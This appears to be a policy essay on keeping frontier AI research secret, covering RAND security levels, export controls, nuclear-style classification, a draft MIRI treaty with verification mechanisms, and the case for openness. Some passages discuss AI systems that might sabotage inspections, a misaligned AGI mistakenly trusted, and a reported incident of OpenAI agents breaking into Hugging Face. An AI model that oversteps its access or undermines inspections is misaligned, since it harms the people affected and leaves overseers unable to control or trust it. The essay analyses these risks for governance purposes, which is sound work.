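|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Formal compartments with their own nondisclosure agreements, no personal devices for research |
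| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Review of staff publications, strict travel policies, two people needed to open the most sensitive material |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Security clearances, no remote work on insights, living quarters on site |

RAND's researchers claim only that a level 5 system could plausibly stop most of these operations. They also don't expect a company to choose the same level for everything. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights.

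The level 2 benchmark for weights requires a company to keep them on servers and off laptops. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still had weights on researchers' laptops. If so, some companies did not meet even the second of the five benchmarks.

Insights are harder to protect, because much of the danger comes from people. The experts RAND consulted worried most about human intelligence operations, such as bribing or seducing an employee, getting a spy hired, or drawing someone into conversation. They disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the damage to productivity and company culture. RAND does not list publication review until level 4, alongside travel restrictions and limits on remote work. DeepMind has reportedly adopted a version of publication review anyway, for commercial reasons.

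In 2025, Anthropic described measures to protect its model weights against non-state attackers, which would be roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. They include a limit on how fast data can leave its network and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions, but neither would stop an employee from explaining a training method to an outsider in conversation.

### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

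A company that doesn't want to speed up the field will keep its training methods secret, as will one that doesn't want to help its competitors. Outsiders can't distinguish these motives until safety and profit conflict.

Some of DeepMind's reported decisions are easier to explain by profit than by safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company held back research in which Google's models performed worse, and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A laboratory that withheld papers for safety would usually want people to know about weaknesses in widely used models, or would at least tell the company that could fix them.

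Anthropic had mixed motives for limiting access to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg noted that the model was expensive to run when Anthropic could barely meet demand for its existing products, and that limiting access also made it harder for Chinese companies to copy the model by distillation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, expected that laboratories' best models might no longer be public in the usual way, because of a combination of limited computing power, economics, competition and safety.

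Mixed motives can strengthen a norm of secrecy as long as they all favor secrecy, but the norm is at risk when publishing becomes profitable. Wasil and colleagues observe that sharing findings can bring in investment and attract talented researchers. A company that has fallen behind may also publish to win over developers or to reduce the leader's advantage. If it had kept its research secret only for profit, it would then have no reason to keep doing so.

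Companies can also show rivals what an unreleased model can do while keeping the model itself secret. According to Інше ТВ, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

The best evidence that a company is withholding something for safety is that it loses money by doing so. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude publicly only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and became a household name. The same restraint would cost Anthropic far more now, since Anews puts its revenue at $30 billion in April 2026, up from $1 billion in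 late 2024.

### How the norms break down

A norm against publishing gets weaker as more laboratories make the same discovery, because any one of them can break it. Suppose ten laboratories make a discovery independently, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it secret for a year. The chance that all ten keep it secret is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Even if each were 99 per cent reliable, there would still be about a one in ten chance of a leak.

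When laboratories judge separately whether a result is too dangerous to publish, the one that worries least is likely to publish it, and a single release ends the secrecy for all of them. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Physicists met the problem in 1939, when a team in Paris published despite Leo Szilard's request for silence. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training models to reason step by step, while its American rivals kept their methods secret.

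Staff can also take secrets with them when they leave. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google DeepMind was struggling to keep its top researchers. RAND's experts considered former employees a feasible source of secrets even for the weakest of the five attackers, because asking someone about an old job takes no technical skill. A company can hold exit interviews and remind people of their nondisclosure agreements. But researchers who leave still remember which experiments worked, and California, where many of the leading companies are, does not enforce most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor.

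Finally, a company can rewrite its own promises. Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, on "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights, if a model reached a certain level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

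The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps the existing security protections and requires the company to guard against insiders, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. However, it includes RAND's security level 4 as a recommendation to the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Some of the revisions added oversight, such as an April change that allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. But Anthropic made all of these changes itself and could reverse them in the same way.

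Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable. A company that paused alone would bear all the losses from pausing, while its rivals could continue the research. But if this argument holds for Anthropic, whose founders started it out of concern for safety, it probably holds for every other company too.

### What a legal rule would mend

A legal rule would help most with this last problem. If the law required the same safeguards of every American laboratory, none would fall behind the others by complying, and none could drop the requirement by revising its own policy. The rule would still not cover laboratories in other countries, and the government might decide not to enforce it. Four months after issuing its control on model weights, BIS announced that it would not enforce the control.

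An EAR listing would not stop a lone company from publishing, which is the most damaging way to break the norm of secrecy. It could even encourage publication, since companies would need licences to share methods with foreign staff only if they kept those methods secret. The ITAR, or compulsory review before publication, might stop a lone publisher if the courts allowed the restriction.

The results for departing staff are also mixed. Export control could deter an engineer from taking a listed method to a company in Shanghai, but not from sharing it with American colleagues at a rival US firm. Trade-secret law already covers both cases, but because it protects the owner's property, it can't keep a method secret once the owner decides to publish it.

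Lawmakers cannot judge a new idea at the moment someone has it. A control list covers technologies that officials already know about, so a truly new training method won't be on it. Compulsory review would involve officials earlier, but they would depend on researchers to send them the right papers. Most ideas for improving AI don't work, so reviewers would also need to know which ones do, and most people with that knowledge work at the laboratories. The law could require every company to have a review board, but the board's members would still have to judge each idea.

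The same is true of guarding a network. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into an American company is already committing a crime, and a licence requirement won't discourage it. The company's own engineers have to limit outgoing data and watch for intruders. The law could require them to meet one of RAND's security levels, which would at least prevent a company from lowering its standards when money is short.

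Governments can probably do more here by helping than by prohibiting. Anthropic has proposed that the United States treat leading AI laboratories like companies in critical infrastructure, such as banks, so that they and government agencies can share information about attackers. IFP, a think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint to level 5, which companies would probably need the government's help to reach.

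## Proposals for a full secrecy regime

A company that reached RAND's level 5 could still choose to publish everything it knew, and a rival could discover the same training method and publish it. Supporters of a full secrecy regime want to prevent both. Their three main proposals are to gather the dangerous work into a single closed project, to classify AI research the way the United States classifies nuclear secrets, and to forbid the research by treaty.

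Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every kind of intellectual work) before China does. The MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty, by contrast, want nobody to build it, possibly for decades.

### A single closed project

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) described what a project would need before anyone should trust it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Yudkowsky wrote it in 2017, and MIRI's staff tried for years to revise it before releasing his draft almost unedited.

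MIRI's own summary of the criteria, also from 2017, begins with strong operational security, to keep outsiders from learning what the project is doing, and research closure, to keep its own people from releasing results. The project would also need trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, a habit of looking for ways its safety measures could fail, enough resources, and a heavy emphasis on alignment. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all of these conditions.

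Secrecy is on the list because it protects the project's lead. MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult, so the project would have to be far enough ahead to spend a long time on safety without a less careful rival overtaking it. If its methods leaked, it would lose that time. MIRI also wanted the project to build the least capable system that could develop some technology to end the danger from everyone else's AI.

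Yudkowsky later became much more pessimistic. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that a handful of coordinated projects could not stop someone else from building AGI three months or two years afterwards. He thought a handful of major governments couldn't either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

Aschenbrenner has more faith in a closed project, if the government runs it. In "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers in a secure location. He doesn't expect the military to employ them directly. The government might work with AI companies as the Pentagon works with Boeing, and the companies might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge. He describes his main claim as a prediction, not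 a recommendation, but he also calls the project the only sane option, so he seems to be recommending it too.

His main argument is about theft. He estimates that the algorithmic insights American laboratories could develop on the way to AGI might be worth as much to whoever had them as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. By comparison, he thinks US chip export controls raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold. He cites an unnamed security expert who expected China to be able to steal an AGI's weights if it made this its top priority, even after a private crash programme to improve security. The expert thought only something like a government project could cut China's chance of success below ten per cent.

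Under the measures Situational Awareness lists, researchers would work in shielded rooms built for handling secrets, hold security clearances, take regular integrity tests, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Data centres would be disconnected from outside networks and guarded and fortified like a secure military base. Anyone who leaked a secret could go to prison. The limits on leaving would address the problem of staff taking methods to their next employer, but no private company could impose them.

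Aschenbrenner thinks the insights can be kept secret because only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough. He also points out that trading firms such as Jane Street keep their secrets, even though he has heard that an employee could destroy such a firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. This is encouraging, but trading firms probably don't face espionage on the scale he expects against AGI.

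*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". It also claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, China would already have the secrets that a closed project started with, and the project could protect only what its researchers discovered later.

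A closed project could also be used to slow AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyzes how to reduce the risks if the US government took direct control of AGI development. Two of its priorities are to keep checking whether the project is on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and to keep the option of moving away from rapid development if it isn't. Officials would need accurate reports from inside the project to do either, because outside scientists could no longer check the work.

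Neither Yudkowsky's criteria nor Aschenbrenner's security measures would restrict researchers outside the project. Aschenbrenner considers this a small problem because he thinks nearly all frontier progress now happens in the leading laboratories and universities are "surprisingly irrelevant". If he is wrong, a university researcher could publish a method that the project was meant to keep secret.

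### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act does bind outsiders. Government information is normally unclassified until an official decides to classify it. The Act reverses this for "Restricted Data", which covers the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of this material to produce energy. Information that fits the definition is secret from the start and stays secret until the government declassifies it.

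Information can be Restricted Data no matter who produced it or how. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public sources. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Even a new combination of public facts can be Restricted Data, as the government argued in 1979 when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

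Only people who have passed a background investigation and need the information for their work may have access to Restricted Data. Since 1954 they have included employees of private companies, because Congress wanted a civilian nuclear industry. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, decides day to day what counts as Restricted Data.

The heaviest penalties depend on the offender's state of mind. Under section 224 of the Act, someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. If the person only had reason to believe the disclosure would have either effect, the maximum is ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

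The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that if users could extract nuclear secrets from openly released weights, the weights might be born secret. If a company kept its weights private and filtered the model's answers, the restrictions might apply only to the answers. But this reasoning covers only what a model can reveal about nuclear weapons, so a cheaper way of training a model is not Restricted Data, however dangerous the resulting model.

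Mark and Scher examine how Congress could extend the approach to AI research itself. Anyone who published a classified finding, including a university or company researcher, would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. Researchers could release a finding once the government declassified it. Mark and Scher call this a sound policy but do not say it should have priority over others.

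Under export control, the San Francisco engineer who halves the cost of training by reordering the data can tell any American how she did it. If Congress made such methods born secret, she might be unable to tell an American colleague unless he had a clearance and a need to know. She would probably need a clearance herself to continue the work lawfully, even though she had made the discovery.

Mark and Scher see no existing law that would allow such a regime. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to show clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance, and AI is one. They consider the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 order on AI, a risky basis for restricting research because it is meant to secure supplies for national defence.

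Rulemaking is also slow. An important new rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a second review. Over those eight months or so, better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result. Officials could skip some of these steps for military or foreign affairs functions, or in an emergency, but Mark and Scher want Congress to write exemptions into the law so that officials don't have to rely on these exceptions.

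A born-secret rule would partly avoid the problem, because it would cover new methods before officials had identified them. But its definition of a secret method would have to be broad enough to include methods nobody had thought of yet, and clear enough for an ordinary programmer to know when she had found one. Such a definition is easier to write for nuclear weapons, because people rarely arrive at a weapon design unintentionally.

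Enforcement would also be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. Bomb designs are little use without material that the public can't buy, whereas people can share AI research and start developing AI on a personal computer. Mark and Scher also cite the case of Jack Teixeira, a National Guardsman who stole military secrets that circulated in online chat rooms in 2023. The authorities found and prosecuted him, but by then the documents were public.

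Even if classification worked perfectly, the research could continue. The US government built the hydrogen bomb in secret under the Atomic Energy Act. For someone who wants to slow capabilities research everywhere, classification is useful mainly because isolated teams learn less from each other.

### The draft treaty

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three MIRI colleagues wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no approval. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

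Better algorithms would weaken these limits quickly. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability level falls by two-thirds every year, which is close to the rate RAND cites. If this continued for five years, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21, and anyone could train it without permission. Eventually home computers might be powerful enough to train it. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

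They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments could respond to a steady decline in the operations needed by lowering the limits, but a jump might come without warning. Researchers might also succeed with a different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than today's methods.

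The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- Improvements in training general-purpose AI that would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence, or greatly reduce the computing power needed to get there.
- Ways of training AI across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or of evading the limits on training.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

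Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general capabilities. It is less clear whether the regime would have restricted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made general-purpose models both more useful and better aligned.

An international body would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, to classify restricted research as controlled or banned. Each government would monitor controlled research and let the division review it, and would have to prevent all banned research. The division could revise the classifications as the field changed, and would answer questions from researchers unsure how their work was classified. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the whole agreement.

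Members would also have to refrain from helping banned research anywhere, whether by funding, teaching, publishing or supplying chips. The wording is broad so that nobody can escape it by dividing the work between countries, such as when a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third.

Each country would need a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and collect reports of accidental discoveries through a secure channel. If the San Francisco engineer found her cheaper training method while doing permitted work, she would report it to the agency instead of posting it online. But the agency would have to share her report with the Research Controls division, where American and Chinese officials could presumably both read it. If the discovery were powerful enough, the treaty would then depend on neither government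 secretly using it.

The drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They also accept that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty, that governments could abuse the powers it gave them, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They don't think the United States could achieve much by stopping alone, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. If one of them still pursued superintelligence, members could take further action to disrupt its work.

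### How to check that the research has stopped

Governments that don't trust each other would want evidence that everyone was complying. In 2026, Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are for finding covert projects. Twelve are for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves high-risk, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, five for checking what known chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He notes that five of the 28 aren't strictly verification, including one in which world leaders publicly condemn secret projects.

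**Pre-publication review** would require high-risk organisations and researchers to submit their results to the verification authority, which would check that the work wasn't banned. Software could do some of the sorting. Computer scientists in high-risk fields could no longer develop their code in public. The review would catch honest mistakes and keep dangerous papers out of circulation, but only after the research was finished, and it would miss teams that never meant to publish.

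**Resident auditors** could notice the work earlier. The authority would place them full-time inside selected organisations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has placed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would supply the auditors. A Chinese auditor in a San Francisco laboratory would be as well placed to learn the laboratory's other secrets as to see banned research.

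**AI-assisted code review** might reveal less. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to the inspectors, such as a new training algorithm. Scher ranks it highest among the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code every time, and trust it to be competent, hard to trick and not inclined to sabotage the inspection. This last requirement is awkward because doubts about whether people can trust AI are the reason for the treaty.

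**Whistleblower rewards** would help to find undeclared projects. The proposal is modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests anonymous channels and a promise of asylum for the informant's family. A secret government project wouldn't pay a fine, though, so the reward would need another source of funding.

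Scher also expects the ban itself to deter much of the research, because most researchers obey the law, investors avoid illegal businesses, and the research would probably become stigmatised. He informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the authorities would enforce the ban.

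Having even 10 per cent of today's researchers carry on might be tolerable if progress slowed in proportion. The computing power needed for a given result would then halve about every six years instead of every eight months or so, and at 1 per cent about every sixty years. But the slowdown would probably be smaller, because the people who carried on would not be a random sample of today's researchers, and some might work for a government with plenty of money and good security.

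The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Investigators could plausibly interview that many people and keep track of where they work. No agency could follow everyone with at least basic technical knowledge of AI, a group that may number in the tens of millions.

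The equipment is harder to find. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two recent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. The draft treaty requires monitoring only for clusters of more than 16 H100s, so a small team could do the same kind of experiment on unmonitored hardware. The team would run into trouble later, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. If it tested its method in a large monitored data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code might recognise something new.

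This is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A government that had one could test its ideas out of inspectors' sight. He expects the problem to get worse as AI systems take over more of the research, perhaps all of it by the time a treaty enters into force. A secret project would then need few human experts, which would leave few people to interview or bribe.

Some of the mechanisms could do serious harm if misused. Scher warns of political repression and excessive surveillance, and a government looking for dissidents could use much of his catalogue, including sting operations, lie detectors and monitoring software on work computers. Supporters of open publication also object to the loss of scientific scrutiny.

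### Comparing the legal approaches

The table compares export control with classification modeled on atomic secrecy and with the draft treaty. It leaves out the closed project because that project's rules would apply only inside it.

| Function | Export control | Classification | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting talk among citizens at home | No | Yes, only cleared people may share the information | Yes, for banned research |
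| Covering independent discovery | Partly, for methods already on a list | Yes, from the moment of discovery | Yes, with a duty on members to collect reports |
| Barring the research itself | No | No, it can continue in secret | Yes, for banned research |
| Vetting people | By nationality only | Yes, through background investigations | Partly, through interviews and checks on employment |
| Preventing theft | Very little | Partly, through guarded storage and need-to-know rules | Partly, through secure handling of accidental discoveries |
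| Binding other states | No | No | Yes, if they join |
| Detecting violations | Partly, through licence records and investigations | Partly, through leak investigations | Partly, with secret data centres the main weakness |

Export controls do not cover conversations among US citizens because Congress granted a power over exports. The deemed-export rule already treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, but it would be hard to extend the term to sharing between Americans.

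Export controls cover only some independent discoveries. If BIS lists a training method, the listing also covers an American who later finds the method herself. But under the EAR she can remove the method from control by publishing it, whereas Phillips could not have made his bomb design free to share by posting it. Officials cannot list a completely new method until they hear of it, and US export law does not apply to a discovery made in Shanghai without American technology.

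An export licence permits a transfer, so a company with no foreign staff or customers never needs one to do research. It could spend years improving a listed method. To stop this, Congress would have to regulate the research itself, which would go beyond export control.

Licensing officers screen people by nationality. They would look closely at a Chinese engineer on a work visa, but an American engineer with large gambling debts and a friend in a foreign intelligence service would need no licence, even though a security clearance investigator would scrutinize the American more closely.

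Theft remains a problem under export controls because licensing only screens transfers that someone applies to make. A careful company may secure controlled files to avoid exporting them by accident, but the EAR don't require it to meet any of RAND's security levels. Classification comes with rules on storage and access, and the government can bar contractors who break them.

The United States can impose conditions on foreign companies that handle American chips or software, and it can ask allies to adopt similar controls. It can't use export law or classification to make China keep its own discoveries secret. Only an agreement could bind another government, and neither country has agreed to anything like the MIRI draft.

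Illegal exports of training methods are hard to detect because a method can leave the country in someone's memory or be shared in conversation, which gives customs officers nothing to inspect as they would a crate of chips. Federal agents investigate illegal exports, but they usually need a tip, a suspicious record or a company that reports itself. Export law has no equivalent of a resident auditor, who works on site and is there when such conversations take place.

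A government could combine the three approaches. Scher and his colleagues suggest that the United States could carry out parts of the treaty through existing law, including the deemed-export rule, the ITAR and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. A secrecy order under the 1951 Act goes further than export control because it can forbid an inventor even to use her own invention, but it applies only to patent applications.

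Classification and the treaty would be harder to combine, because the treaty would let foreign inspectors see information that classification is meant to keep from their governments. The Atomic Energy Act offers a partial solution. According to Mark and Scher, it lets the government declassify nuclear information to help verify arms-control treaties. A similar provision for AI would leave American officials to decide which training methods a Chinese auditor could see.

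## The case for open publication

Any rule that hides research from rivals also hides it from scientists who might find mistakes in it. Supporters of open publication think this loss of scrutiny reduces safety more than secrecy improves it. They also argue that secrecy gives too much power to a few people, drives away the foreign-born researchers on whom American AI depends, and leads rival states to believe that the field is worth a race.

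### Short-run gains and long-run risks

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined whether the world would be better off if AI developers were more open. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas, and releasing source code as soon as practicable.

Bostrom thought openness was fairly clearly good in the short run. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't leave less of it for anyone else, so publishing it helps more people at almost no extra cost. The effect over several years is harder to predict, because a company that can't keep its ideas to itself may spend less on finding new ones. A rule forcing every developer to be open could therefore speed up research or slow it down. A single laboratory choosing to be more open would probably speed research up, and he expected faster progress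 to be good on balance for some time.

His main worry is the last stage of a race to build superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. He imagines a developer that needs six months of extra work to make a finished AI controllable. With a nine-month lead, it could do the work and still be first. If publication had cut the lead to two months, it would have to skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

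How much this matters depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want superintelligence sooner, for the medicine it might bring. Someone who cares equally about future generations should worry more about extinction, and Bostrom judged a closer race to be a serious drawback from that point of view.

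Bostrom also suggested that developers could be open early and closed later. If superintelligence is far off, anything published today will have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing it has little downside. This argument was more reassuring in 2017 than it is now, when many researchers expect the final stage within years. Another problem, which Bostrom saw, is that a laboratory that can close whenever it likes hasn't really promised to share anything.

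### Who can check a secret system

Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He once thought openness was dangerous for much the same reason as Bostrom. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) explained why he changed his mind.

Kokotajlo expects the first company to build AGI to hide it for some months, because its leaders will fear a public backlash and faster competition. In that time, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, since each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely end up with a misaligned superhuman AI that they believed was aligned. Axios's later report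 of powerful unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic makes the predicted secrecy look plausible.

Secrecy may harm safety more than capabilities, even though it keeps outsiders from improving either. Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily. A developer who overrates a model's ability finds out when the model fails at a task, whereas an overrated safety measure may appear to work until it is needed. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's optimism and, since everyone benefits from safety, may be more willing to spend time on it. Bostrom adds that an exceptionally careful laboratory might be worse off if it opened up, because less conscientious people would join in.

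The field's own rules support outside checking. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), the guide for authors and reviewers at one of the largest AI conferences, asks researchers who release their work to make the code, weights and settings accessible "to enable external scrutiny and auditing". It also says submissions should contain enough information for others to reproduce the results. But the handbook's code of ethics calls for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, so even a conference devoted to publication supports some limits on openness.

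Supporters of secrecy can reply that an inspector needs access, not a published paper. In his 2026 essay *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht notes that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had the job of finding out what went wrong at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company can open its records to such a group without telling its competitors how it trains its models.

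Kokotajlo's own proposals are surprisingly close to this. He wants companies to publish their best internal test results and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use. Each company would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its AI isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without clearing their comments first. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the safety cases and studying the models. But he wants to keep the weights away from terrorists. None of his proposals requires a company to publish its training methods, so a company could adopt them all and still keep most of its algorithmic insights secret.

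People who want to halt advanced AI research reply that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, even a large number of critics could show only that a safety case is bad, not how to fix it. On this view, openness would help mainly by alarming the public enough to stop the work.

### Allied experts and weapons tests

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the best people to run these tests are not American. U.S. export controls already make it harder for them to do this outside checking, as *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes.

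A tester might ask a model to design a pathogen and write the laboratory steps for making it, then record what the model got right and how easily its safeguards failed. If the answers contain controlled information, letting a foreign colleague read them can be a deemed export. The exclusion for published information usually doesn't apply, because a company's confidential test results aren't public. A model can also combine public facts into new information that the law controls.

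The EAR cover proprietary information on how to produce ricin, Nipah virus or the 1918 strain of influenza. Companies need no licence to share certain biological technology with nationals of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. They will often need one to share it with experts from elsewhere.

The ITAR, which cover agents designed or modified for military use, are much stricter. They have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these don't apply to information about biological agents. A British employee in San Francisco may therefore be allowed to read her company's test results on ricin, but the company would need the State Department's authorisation before she could discuss a model's advice on weaponising anthrax spores. A single round of testing could require approvals from two departments for several people.

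A first licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay the product, test with Americans only, or risk breaking the law. Even American testers have some reason to worry, because the EAR forbid them to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons, and BIS had not said explicitly that honest testing was legally safe. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should be, but fear the uncertainty could discourage researchers.

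They don't name a test that a company cancelled or weakened for these reasons, so the size of the harm is unknown. The best sign that the problem is real is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House. It listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests.

Export law can also encourage developers to test their models. If a public model gave controlled biological information to foreign users, its developer might be responsible for the export, and so has good reason to check beforehand whether the model can provide such information. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep this incentive and improve the rest of the system with clearer guidance, faster decisions and a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff. Companies can already apply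 for authorisations that last several years.

The ricin example supports exempting safety testers from export controls, which a supporter of the controls could accept. Nobody in this dispute wants to publish the recipe itself. The example also shows a risk of putting training methods on a control list. An outside researcher studying whether a new method made models more deceptive would need to see the method, and if she were foreign, the company might need a licence to show her. Bloomfield and colleagues were writing about rules that the government had never designed for AI, though, and the drafters of a new listing could include the exemption from the start.

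### Power in a few hands

Even if a secret AGI were well aligned, the people in charge of it could misuse it. Kokotajlo warns that they could use it to take over the US government, and that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted by smaller abuses, such as asking the AI how to avoid being tried for reckless decisions they had made along the way. He used to think the answer was to make sure that good people developed AGI first, but now thinks that good people would be tempted too.

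Telling the President the secret would not help much. Kokotajlo expects even a company with bad intentions to tell the White House early, because officials who are already involved will treat a later whistleblower as a traitor.

Leicht worries more about the government itself. He expects officials to respond to one real danger after another by making companies ask the government's permission before they release models, host them or export their weights. He recommends spending an afternoon reading the ITAR, the EAR and the Defense Production Act to see how quickly a President could turn an AI company into something close to an arm of the state. Once officials classify the important information, intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to make decisions, and outsiders can't disprove this. He thought the White House's refusal to publish its framework for access to the most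 advanced models looked like a step in this direction.

Leicht finds the case for tighter AI security "too good on the substance" to attack directly, since capable models will otherwise reach people who do far more damage than a break-in at Hugging Face. He would rather spread the government's new powers over AI among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators. That would limit the abuse of secrecy without requiring anyone to publish capabilities research.

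Publishing everything might not spread power widely. Bostrom reasons that if all developers have the same algorithms, the ones with the most computing power will win, and those will mostly be governments and companies that are already rich. But if computing power is plentiful and only one final idea is missing, a small group could add that idea to the field's published work and be the first to build superintelligence. Without open publication, the group would have to make every discovery itself, which would favour large projects.

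Bostrom also thinks it could be dangerous for many independent powers to have advanced AI. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, every additional group that has it increases the risk of disaster. He thinks the world may need some way to coordinate at the highest level, and that this is probably easier to arrange among fewer actors, though he does not assume that a small group would rule well.

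### Foreign-born researchers and a conference boycott

The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, policy researchers Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call this self-defeating. They cite the think tank MacroPolo's finding that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, so a ban on foreign nationals shuts most engineers out of their own laboratories' best models.

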